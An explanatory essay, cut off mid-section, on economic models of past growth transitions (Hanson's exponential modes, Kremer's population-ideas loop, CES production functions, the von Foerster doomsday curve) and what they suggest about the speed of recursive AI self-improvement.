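# Economic models of past jumps in optimisation power and what they imply for self-improving AI

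## The transitions, the growth curves and the terms

For most of the Earth's history, the capacity to reshape the world grew extremely slowly. It began to grow much faster at a few points, with human brains and culture, with farming, and with industry. Economists have modelled these transitions, and some of them, along with AI forecasters, have used the models to ask how fast and in what manner AI would develop if AI systems built better AI systems. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Forecasts range from a loop that fizzles out to a world economy that doubles every few weeks, and a good part of the spread comes from what each forecaster measures and which curve they fit to it.

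### Three transitions

Before humans, improvements came from natural selection. Genes changed at random, and the changes that helped an organism reproduce became more common. Animals also learn, but most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so learning added little that lasted.

Human brains and culture changed this over a long period with no agreed starting point. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, begins his series about two million years ago, with perhaps ten thousand human ancestors. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, doubts that it makes sense to start before language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago. Earlier hominins made handaxes, but Roodman suggests that the technique may have spread no faster than the toolmakers' descendants did. With language, people could learn an idea from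 a stranger, and a group could keep it after its inventor died.

Farming grew for several thousand years before it came to dominate the world economy, which Hanson estimates happened around 5000 BC. Farmers could preserve improvements in their crops and herds by choosing which plants and animals to breed. The same land also fed far more people, any of whom might discover the next improvement.

Industry took off in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Hanson suggests that the underlying change was in how knowledge spread. Seeds and tools had previously spread from place to place among people who were not very specialised, but specialists now wrote for others in their subject. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Hanson has little confidence in this explanation because it rests on a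 rough match between two growth rates.

Of these transitions, only the rise of humans changed the brain itself. Farmers and engineers had much the same brains as the hunters before them, which is one reason people disagree about whether the shifts to farming and industry help predict what would happen if a machine redesigned its own mind.

### Optimisation power and its proxies

A gene pool, a brain and a research laboratory have little in common physically, so comparing them calls for a measure of what they achieve. Optimisation power is such a measure: the capacity of a process to steer the world into outcomes that chance would rarely produce. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put a number on it in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by the standard of the process in question (for natural selection, how well an organism reproduces). Then count the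 outcomes at least as good as the one that the process reached:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If one arrangement in 1,024 would do as well, reaching it takes 10 bits. One in a million takes about 20.

Nobody can do this count for a steam engine, and Yudkowsky concedes that exact figures can't be obtained for most real problems. A reader objected in the comments that the score also ignores the number of attempts, so a design that took evolution a million years gets the same number of bits as an equally good one that took an engineer an afternoon. Yudkowsky keeps the idea because he thinks it helps to explain causes. Without it, he argues in *Life's Story Continues*, history has "mysterious unexplained progress modes" that change now and then.

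Economists use population or world output instead, because estimates of both exist. What connects the two for most of history is the Malthusian economy, in which extra output becomes extra people and income per head stays near subsistence. If Y is output, L is population and c is a subsistence income, then

L = Y / c

A better plough therefore leads, after some generations, to a larger population. Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BC by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each a year, which gives $1.6 billion. Output stayed roughly proportional to population until 1800. Since then it has grown much faster, and population has become a poor measure of what people can do. Hanson and Roodman both prefer output for that reason, and Roodman adds that it is a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

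Scholars estimate early output from early population, so before 1800 the two series are nearly the same evidence in different units. The population figures are also partly guesswork. McEvedy and Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, denied pulling numbers out of the sky, but then conceded that they occasionally had.

World output also doesn't measure intelligence, since it rises with more people, better tools or more trade, whether or not anyone has become cleverer. Nor does it cover the time before humans, when there was no economy to measure. Hanson therefore adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage, with the largest brains doubling in size about every 34 million years, but he admits that brain size does not translate very directly into world product. The narrowness of the target a process hits would fit the question better, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion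 Microeconomics*, grants that it does not correspond closely to most of what historians can observe.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for whatever is growing: population, output, knowledge or the capability of an AI system. A single equation covers most of the curves that people have proposed:

dA/dt = kA^m

The left side is the rate at which A grows. The constant k scales that rate, and the growth exponent m sets how strongly it depends on the current size of A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the cases, which differ in what happens to the doubling time.

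| m | Growth | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | slower than linear | takes more than twice as long |
| 0 | linear | takes twice as long |
| between 0 and 1 | faster than linear, slower than exponential | takes longer, but less than twice as long |
| 1 | exponential | takes the same time |
| above 1 | hyperbolic | takes less time |

Each doubling takes exactly 2^(1−m) times as long as the previous one. Some writers state the same law in terms of the percentage growth rate. Roodman, commenting on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, writes it as g = s·y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy and B is m − 1. Growth is exponential when B = 0, and when B = 1 an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

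Suppose that A starts at 1 and that the first doubling takes 100 years. At m = 1 every later doubling takes 100 years as well, and after 199 years A stands at just under 4. At m = 2 the doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, and so on. The solution is

A(t) = 200 / (200 − t)

with t in years. After 150 years A is 4, which is not yet dramatically different from the exponential's 2.8. After 199 years it is 200. At 200 years the formula divides by zero: infinitely many doublings have fitted into a finite time, because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200. Any m above 1 ends this way, and a smaller m only moves the date. At m = 1.1, with the same first doubling, the curve reaches infinity after about 1,500 years.

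Hardly anyone believes that such an infinity will happen. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, but the curve had failed long before, since population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Ord suggests reading these infinities as physicists often read theirs, as a sign that some force missing from the model must take over before the predicted date. Exponential models break down too, since the growth usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. A hyperbola can still be a good model for a while, and because it climbs so steeply, even a short period may cover an enormous range of A.

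Ord adds two cautions about reading m off a graph. First, growth can be faster than exponential yet stay finite at every date. If dA/dt = A log A, for instance, A grows as an exponential of an exponential. So if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be faster than exponential growth but not evidence that the measure was heading to infinity at some finite date. Second, the exponent depends on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The exponent is 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second. Intelligence lacks the fairly natural units that dollars and head counts have, so a claim about its growth exponent means little unless the scale is specified.

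### Production functions and the CES function

The growth equation lumps everything into A. Economists usually want to know what goes into the growth, and for that they use a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = A · K^γ · L^(1−γ)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is now the level of technology, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital counts. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and doubling only one of them gives less. Feedback enters when output pays for more of the inputs. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, for example, more people have more ideas, and the ideas feed more people.

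That formula fixes how easily one input can stand in for another. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") makes this adjustable. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research, with K as the computing power for experiments and L as the thinking, by humans or AI, that goes into the research:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

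The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and computing power have equal weight and both start at 1, and thinking then increases 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, the inputs replace each other easily and research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the ordinary production function and effort rises tenfold. If σ is ½, the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other, and effort stays below 2 however much thinking is added. Much of the argument over self-improving AI is about whether AI research is more like the first case or the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses the same formula to combine research tasks instead of inputs. Hanson uses a version of it to join an old way of growing to a new one, with the parameter controlling how abrupt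 the change is.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI might produce a jump of its own is older than most of these models. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes this condition, along with Good's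 forecast that people would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. They did not build one in that time.

The argument gives a reason to expect a loop but no estimate of its rate. A machine might design a successor that is a tenth better, which designs one a hundredth better, and the series could stall near where it began. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

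Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a model with a specific rate in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that they take two years to double computing speed. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. This is the same m = 2 curve over a shorter period. Ord, who retells the model, finds it instructive but points out that faster chips have so far required ever more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation.

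Writers since Good have used "intelligence explosion" for several different growth curves. The strictest reserve it for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Whitfill and Wu come close to this. They define it as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, and they derive conditions for hyperbolic growth or something like it. Tadepalli requires only acceleration that sustains itself while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed, but mentions infinity in finite time as another reasonable definition. The two coincide in Tadepalli's model, though Ord's examples show that they need not. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which AI builds better AI "faster and better than the last time" and the result is exponential growth. However, if every round were both quicker and larger than the last, growth would normally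 be faster than exponential.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This is the most usable definition because one can check it against a calendar and it does not depend on how a growth curve behaves at infinity.

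### Speed and character

Two people can both expect an intelligence explosion in this sense and still disagree widely about its speed and character. Speed is how fast things grow after the jump, and a doubling time measures it well enough. Character covers whether the jump is sudden or drawn out, whether the acceleration continues, and whether the jump happens inside one project or across the whole economy.

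In Hanson's fit, the sharper of the two past transitions led to slower growth. Farming replaced hunting sharply, yet the farming economy still took about nine centuries to double. The change to industry was much more gradual and led to doubling times of years.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, says that whether an acceleration lasts depends on whether progress in AI research feeds on itself, how long each round of improvement takes and what resources are available. It also notes that a larger gain in one round need not shorten the next. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate only while AI was taking over the research, then settle into a very fast exponential and finally level off.

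A growth curve for the world can't show how concentrated power becomes, because A is a total and the equation is the same whoever owns it. Hanson has also modelled an economy of software copies of human brains, and found that it would double within months with no mind smarter than today's smartest people. Yudkowsky envisions one AI that rewrites its own software and pulls ahead of everyone else. Chan and colleagues worry particularly about one actor pulling ahead, since a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. The leader would gain much less if every country's research sped up tenfold together.

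## Growth as a series of separate exponential modes

In Hanson's model, m = 1 in every period of history, and growth accelerates only in the transitions between periods. Each period is a growth mode, in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate until a faster mode overtakes it. Historians had long described growth this way, and economists had modelled the industrial revolution as a switch between two exponentials, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted a sequence of exponentials to the whole of human history. If a further switch resembled the earlier ones, his preferred fit implies that the world economy would then double about every two weeks.

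### Fitting the curve

The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated world product from population figures going back to one million BC. The oldest of those figures were forty-year-old speculations from a single source, so Hanson replaced them with newer estimates of about ten thousand people at two million BC and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points and expressed world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

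The best hyperbola through these points reaches infinity in 2004 and has an average error of 10%. Hanson's first alternative is a plain sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has its own starting size c and doubling time T. A fast term that starts tiny makes no visible difference until it overtakes the others, and the growth rate of the whole economy then rises to match it. With four terms, the average error falls to 1.8%. The doubling times are 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. Three of these look like hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903, doesn't correspond to anything in particular. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches from one term to the next too abruptly to match the slow rise of industry, and the fit is visibly worse without it.

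Hanson therefore joined the terms with a form of the CES function:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a controls how abrupt the changeover is. At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. As a grows, C approaches the larger of the two modes. He combined hunting with farming in this way, then combined the result with industry. Three modes now fit the data with an average error of 1.7%.

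| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

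This version has the same number of adjustable parameters as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is only 8.5% smaller. Its main advantage is that every term now has a name.

These figures come from Hanson's May 2000 revision. He revised the paper again that October, and his later abstract describes the same three modes in rounder numbers, with each multiplying world product by a few hundred and growing about a hundred times faster than the one before.

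### Sharp and gradual transitions

Differentiating the CES formula shows what the powers do. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates:

g = (1 − w)·g_old + w·g_new, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

If a is large, the weight w rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as soon as y passes x. If a is close to 0, w barely responds to the sizes of the two modes. For w to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, y must grow by a factor of 81^(1/a) relative to x. For farming, where a is 2.4, that factor is about six, which takes fewer than three doublings, or roughly 2,400 years. For industry, where a is 0.094, it takes 67 doublings, or roughly 430 years. The transition to industry therefore took fewer years than the transition to farming, but many more doublings of the new mode.

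This also explains two odd entries in the table. Industry takes the lead only in 2020, and its doubling time is 6.3 years, although the world economy has never grown that fast. On the fitted curve, the doubling time is about 96 years in 1750, 27 years in 1900 and 14 years in 2000, and it approaches 6.3 years only much later. Hanson says in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the transition to industry is not over yet. He concedes that the "old" mode is then hard to read literally as farming, because much of the modern non-farm economy would have to count as old.

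In his view, farming substituted for hunting because both needed the same land and labour, while industry complemented farming. Better farms freed workers for factories, and farms often adopted the factories' technology.

A power of 2.4 is hard to fit with that reading. In an ordinary production function a equals (σ − 1)/σ, so σ = 1/(1 − a). The upper limit is a = 1, where σ is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes. A power of 2.4 would make σ about −0.7, which has no meaning as an elasticity of substitution. Two equal economies would then produce only a third more than one alone. That might describe hunters and farmers crowding each other off the land, but it doesn't describe inputs that work together. Industry's power of 0.094 gives a σ of about 1.1, which economists would normally class as mild substitution. The powers are safer to use as measures of how abrupt each transition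 was than as evidence of why it was that abrupt.

### The two-week forecast

To forecast the next mode's doubling time, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble one of the past three. This gives a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by farming's speed-up of about 250 gives 1.3 weeks, and the other two speed-ups give slightly more than two.

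The other fit, the four-term sum, gives a much less precise forecast. It implies a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up recurs. Its industrial mode grows more slowly, and its unexplained 58-year term adds two small speed-ups to the sample. Hanson's first announcement of the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), therefore gave a range from one month to four years. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, but their forecasts range from under two weeks to four years.

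The forecast for the next growth mode depends heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time, which comes from a CES fit to an unfinished transition. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson starts from the observed doubling time of about 15 years, takes past speed-ups of 60 to 250, and forecasts a doubling time between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his stated range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

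Later growth gives some reason to doubt that figure. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Hanson's CES curve implies that it should have risen about 2.7-fold. Two decades that include a financial crisis can't settle the matter, but the economy was not speeding up towards a doubling every six years.

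Hanson also worked out how a new mode might begin, assuming a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, a transition as gradual as the one to industry, and a first noticeable effect in 2041. That year the growth rate would be 6% above its previous level (5.3% instead of 5%, for example), compared with less than 0.4% above it the year before. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even a transition this gradual would give people a few years' warning at most.

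The date is much less certain than the speed. Hanson tried two assumptions about what past modes have in common. Under each, he compared industry with the earlier output modes and then with brain growth.

| Assumption | Next switch, judging by output modes | Next switch, judging by brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum fit: each mode multiplies world product by a similar amount | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
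| CES fit: the same | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES fit: each mode doubles a similar number of times while it dominates | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed before Hanson published. Under the first assumption, the CES fit gives a future date only if it includes the growth of animal brains.

As a check, Hanson refitted both curves to data that stopped in 1900 and predicted growth up to 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase, and the actual increase was 37-fold. The CES curve predicted only 22-fold, because without the twentieth-century data it put the transition to industry in about 2060. It still gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concludes that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of transition dates.

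This is a fair test of whether the curves can extend a mode that has already begun, but it is weak evidence of whether they can predict a new one, because industry was well under way by 1900. A forecaster in 1600 with roughly Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups, and predicted that the next mode would double about every four to six years. That is close if industry's true figure is 6.3 years, and a few times too fast if it is 15. The predicted date would have been much less accurate. If the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, they would have expected industry to take over after AD 3200.

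### Why a faster mode might have to wait

If the economy could grow a hundred times faster, we need to explain why it didn't do so earlier. Hanson suggests the simplest explanation is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, the chance of discovering a new mode may be proportional to the size of the economy, because a larger economy makes more attempts. Either way, the switch comes at roughly a predetermined scale.

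Hanson sees a hint of a minimum scale for new growth modes when he plots growth rates against world product, since the graph looks roughly like a staircase. World product rises by a factor of a few hundred at about the same growth rate, then the rate jumps. A minimum scale would explain the steps, and it gives some reason to count doublings of world product when estimating the date of the next jump. But we can't infer from it how large the next threshold is, or whether there is one.

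In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson proposed another theory of distinct growth modes, based on investment. He argued that people's impatience to consume normally limits how much they invest. If some technology raised the returns on investment enough, the world's total wealth would become the limit instead, and growth would be much faster. If historical trends continued, that switch would come about a century and a half from then.

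### Machines that replace workers

Hanson chooses his candidate for the next mode partly by ruling out alternatives. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he argues that no improvement to a single small sector could transform growth. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of US output, so even radical nanotechnology would do little more than make its capital cheap. But wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything.

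He had already modelled such an economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with an ordinary production function:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ, with L = H + U

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is general technology. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. Ordinary computers multiply the value of labour, which is why wages have risen alongside them. Machine workers add to the workforce, so they compete with people for the same jobs.

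At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Computer prices keep falling until building one becomes profitable. Investors then add machine workers until the last one just covers its cost. After that, wages fall along with the price of computers, perhaps below what a human can live on, although people who own a steady share of the capital could still become much richer.

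The growth rate before and after this point follows from one formula:

g_Y = (g_A + α′·g_H − γ′·g_P) / (1 − β − γ′)

Here g is the growth rate of each quantity, and P is the price of computers. Before machine workers are used, α′ = α and γ′ = γ. Afterwards, α′ = 0 and γ′ = α + γ, because computers also supply the labour.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year. Before the switch, the top of the fraction is 2.07% and the bottom is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, the top is 10.4% and the bottom is 0.23, so the economy grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. The top rises because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the bottom shrinks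 because output can buy more workers, who produce more output.

The machines in this model only need to do people's jobs and be cheap to make. Unlike Good's, they don't design better machines.

The result is fairly robust to a few jobs staying human. If customers insist on human service for work that accounts for 5% of output, the doubling time is 27 months. The result also doesn't require machines to take every job at once. In a version with many kinds of job, Hanson finds that machines could go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years, if people's advantage over computers is only three times greater at the three-quarter mark than at the one-quarter mark.

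Other assumptions matter much more. The 45% depends on computer prices halving every two years, however fast the economy grows. When Hanson instead lets technology improve with production experience, shifting less than 1% of output from human labour to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Shifting slightly more makes growth accelerate continually. His main model avoids this because he assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, partly so that steady growth is possible. The model therefore can't be evidence that the next mode would be exponential.

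It also falls well short of the historical forecast, because eighteen months is about forty times longer than two weeks. Hanson describes his parameters as conservative, and stronger feedback could close the gap. But the calculation he defends in detail supports a tenfold speed-up, and anything near a hundredfold has to be inferred from the pattern in past modes.

### How much the past modes can support

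The evidence for that pattern is thin. The forecast uses three speed-ups, and only two of them compare one economy with another. The third divides the doubling time of the largest animal brains by that of the early human population, and measuring brains in a different unit would change the result. For example, if an animal's abilities rose with the square of its brain size, they would have doubled every 17 million years. The speed-up to hunting would then be about 75, and the forecast doubling time based on it would be about a month. The forecast speed is not very sensitive to the choice of unit, but the forecast dates are, because the number of doublings in the brain era would rise from 16 to 32.

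The hunting mode rests on very few observations. The two early population figures and an estimate of about four million people in 10,000 BC lie close to a single exponential, but they can't show what happened in the hundreds of thousands of years between them. The genetic study Hanson relied on found only that exponential growth could not be rejected. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thinks the period was probably messy, with human evolution and changes in climate driving most of the variation in population.

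Hanson admits that the early data are poor, and has looked for other evidence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says his model implies that there was no great revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Growth should instead have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed. He welcomes archaeological finds that support this, including stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden creative explosion, but they are hard to reconcile with his own fitted power of 2.4, which puts most of the change to farming within a few thousand years. An acceleration lasting 100,000 years would need a power much closer to the one for industry. If farming also came on gradually, past transitions give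 less reason to expect the next one to be abrupt.

Roodman's more basic complaint is that the model, taken literally, implies that "the seeds of every economic revolution" existed two million years ago and have grown ever since at their own fixed rates. Nothing that happened along the way could bring industry forward or delay it. Projected backwards, an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years shrinks by a factor of about 10^48 over a thousand years, so in AD 1020 it would have amounted to far less than one person's output. Roodman wants a model in which growth depends on the current state of the economy, but he has seen no simple one that produces separate jumps.

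The natural reply is the minimum-scale explanation, in which each new mode depends on how large the economy has become. The backward extension of the curve is then just a by-product of the formula. But Hanson never turned this explanation into an equation and fitted it, so it describes a different model from the one he tested. Roodman also objects that Hanson does not explicitly model the random errors around his curve. Without such a model, we can't calculate how much more likely the data are under separate modes than under the main rival, a single accelerating curve.

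In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or growth, though he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Yudkowsky rejects the extrapolation for a machine that redesigns its own mind, because the earlier modes all depended on human brains. Hanson defends it by arguing that past transitions are among the few concrete guides anyone has. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also to ignore the patterns. In the original paper, he adds that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

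Roodman points out that the same reasoning can extend beyond one more mode. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last, a further one could follow within days, and the sequence would run to infinity much as a hyperbola does. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable and expected growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next switch. By 2023, in *AI Risk Again*, on Overcoming Bias, he allowed that another mode might plausibly follow the next one within a year or two. He had also loosened his forecast of the next transition. It would probably come sometime in the next few centuries and last about a decade, with AI as its most likely cause, and the economy would then double "every few months or faster". That is several times slower than the two-week doubling he forecast in 2000, and close to the result of applying his past speed-ups to the 15-year doubling time.

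## Growth as one loop between population and ideas

The main alternative to separate growth modes is a single accelerating curve. More people have more ideas, and better ideas feed more people, who then have more ideas. On this view, farming and industry were periods in one process that had always been speeding up. Growth at any moment depends on the existing population, which is the kind of dependence that Roodman found missing from Hanson's model.

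### Deriving the curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with people working a fixed area of land:

Y = A · L^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is population, and α is between 0 and 1. Because the land doesn't grow, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per head, A·L^(α−1), falls as population rises. Suppose that the population grows whenever income is above some level c and shrinks whenever it is below. It then settles where income equals c:

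L = (A/c)^(1/(1−α))

In the Malthusian part of the argument, better technology eventually supports more people, each as poor as before. If α is ⅔, the power 1/(1−α) is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

The other half concerns ideas. An idea costs the same to find however many people use it, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and all of them can use the results. Kremer therefore assumes that technology grows at the rate gL, where g is the research productivity of one person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

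growth rate of L = gL / (1−α)

Multiplying both sides by L gives dL/dt = [g/(1−α)]·L². This is the growth equation with m = 2, so each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

The exponent of exactly 2 depends on ideas never getting harder to find. Kremer drops this assumption by using a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = g · L^λ · A^(−β)

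Here λ measures how much faster research goes when more people do it. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they learn enough from each other to make up for that. The other parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Substituting this into the population equation gives

m = 1 + λ − β(1−α)

Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If α is ⅔, m is 1⅔ and growth is still hyperbolic. With the same α and λ, growth would keep accelerating until β reached 3. Growth can therefore accelerate even as new ideas become much harder to find, as long as each advance still increases the number of people looking for them.

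### Kremer's evidence

Kremer tested the simple version on 37 periods of world population growth between one million BC and 1990. His main regression gives

growth rate (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (in billions)

The constant is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Using only the data since 200 BC hardly changes the slope. Three other sets of historical estimates give slopes between about 0.5 and 0.8. When Kremer also estimated the exponent from the data, m came out between 1.9 and 2.4, though he warns that these estimates are imprecise.

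The 92% is less impressive than it looks because it depends mostly on the last few centuries. Population and its growth rate were both tiny for most of the sample and large at the end. In Kremer's own data, the world's 5 million people in 5000 BC were increasing by 0.034% a year, about thirteen times the rate that the slope implies. That error hardly affects the fit because it is so small compared with modern growth rates of 1% or 2%. Kremer also concedes that some exponential functions of the date would explain the growth rates as well as population does, although he can think of few economic variables that grew that way. Ben Garfinkel and others have questioned both the fit and the reliability of the ancient figures.

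Kremer's other test compares regions instead of periods. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If they all started with similar technology and population densities, the largest region had the most potential inventors and should have advanced fastest. Kremer chose the model's growth coefficient to match the Old World's population density in 1500, then calculated the densities of the other regions.

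| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order among the four inhabited regions would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

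This is better evidence for the mechanism than the regression is, because it can't result from two quantities that both happened to rise over time. But there are only five cases, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The model also predicts the ranking better than it predicts the densities themselves. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. Matching the Old World requires a growth coefficient about six times the one from the regression, so one constant can't describe both the farming era and the modern era.

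### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The curve is older than Kremer's explanation of it. When von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted it in 1960 to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years, they had no economic model. They simply supposed that people who can communicate act together against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster instead of running into its limits. Their best fit was

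N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. This corresponds to an m of about 2.01. At a population of one billion it gives growth of 0.53% a year, almost exactly what Kremer found 33 years later with a much longer series.

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact date a joke in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Von Foerster did not believe in the outcome either. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and says he wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did.

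The formula worked for about three decades. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, close to the actual 5.3 billion. Its error then grew very quickly, because the hyperbola kept accelerating after real population growth had stopped doing so. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula implies that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the start of 2026, it gives just over 200 billion people.

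Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections, puts the actual population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year. At that rate it will be about 8.33 billion on 13 November. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower July figure of 8.2 billion. Kremer's slope implies that a population of this size would grow by more than 4% a year, about five times the actual rate.

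### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Starvation and overcrowding had little to do with the failure. Extra output had stopped turning into extra people.

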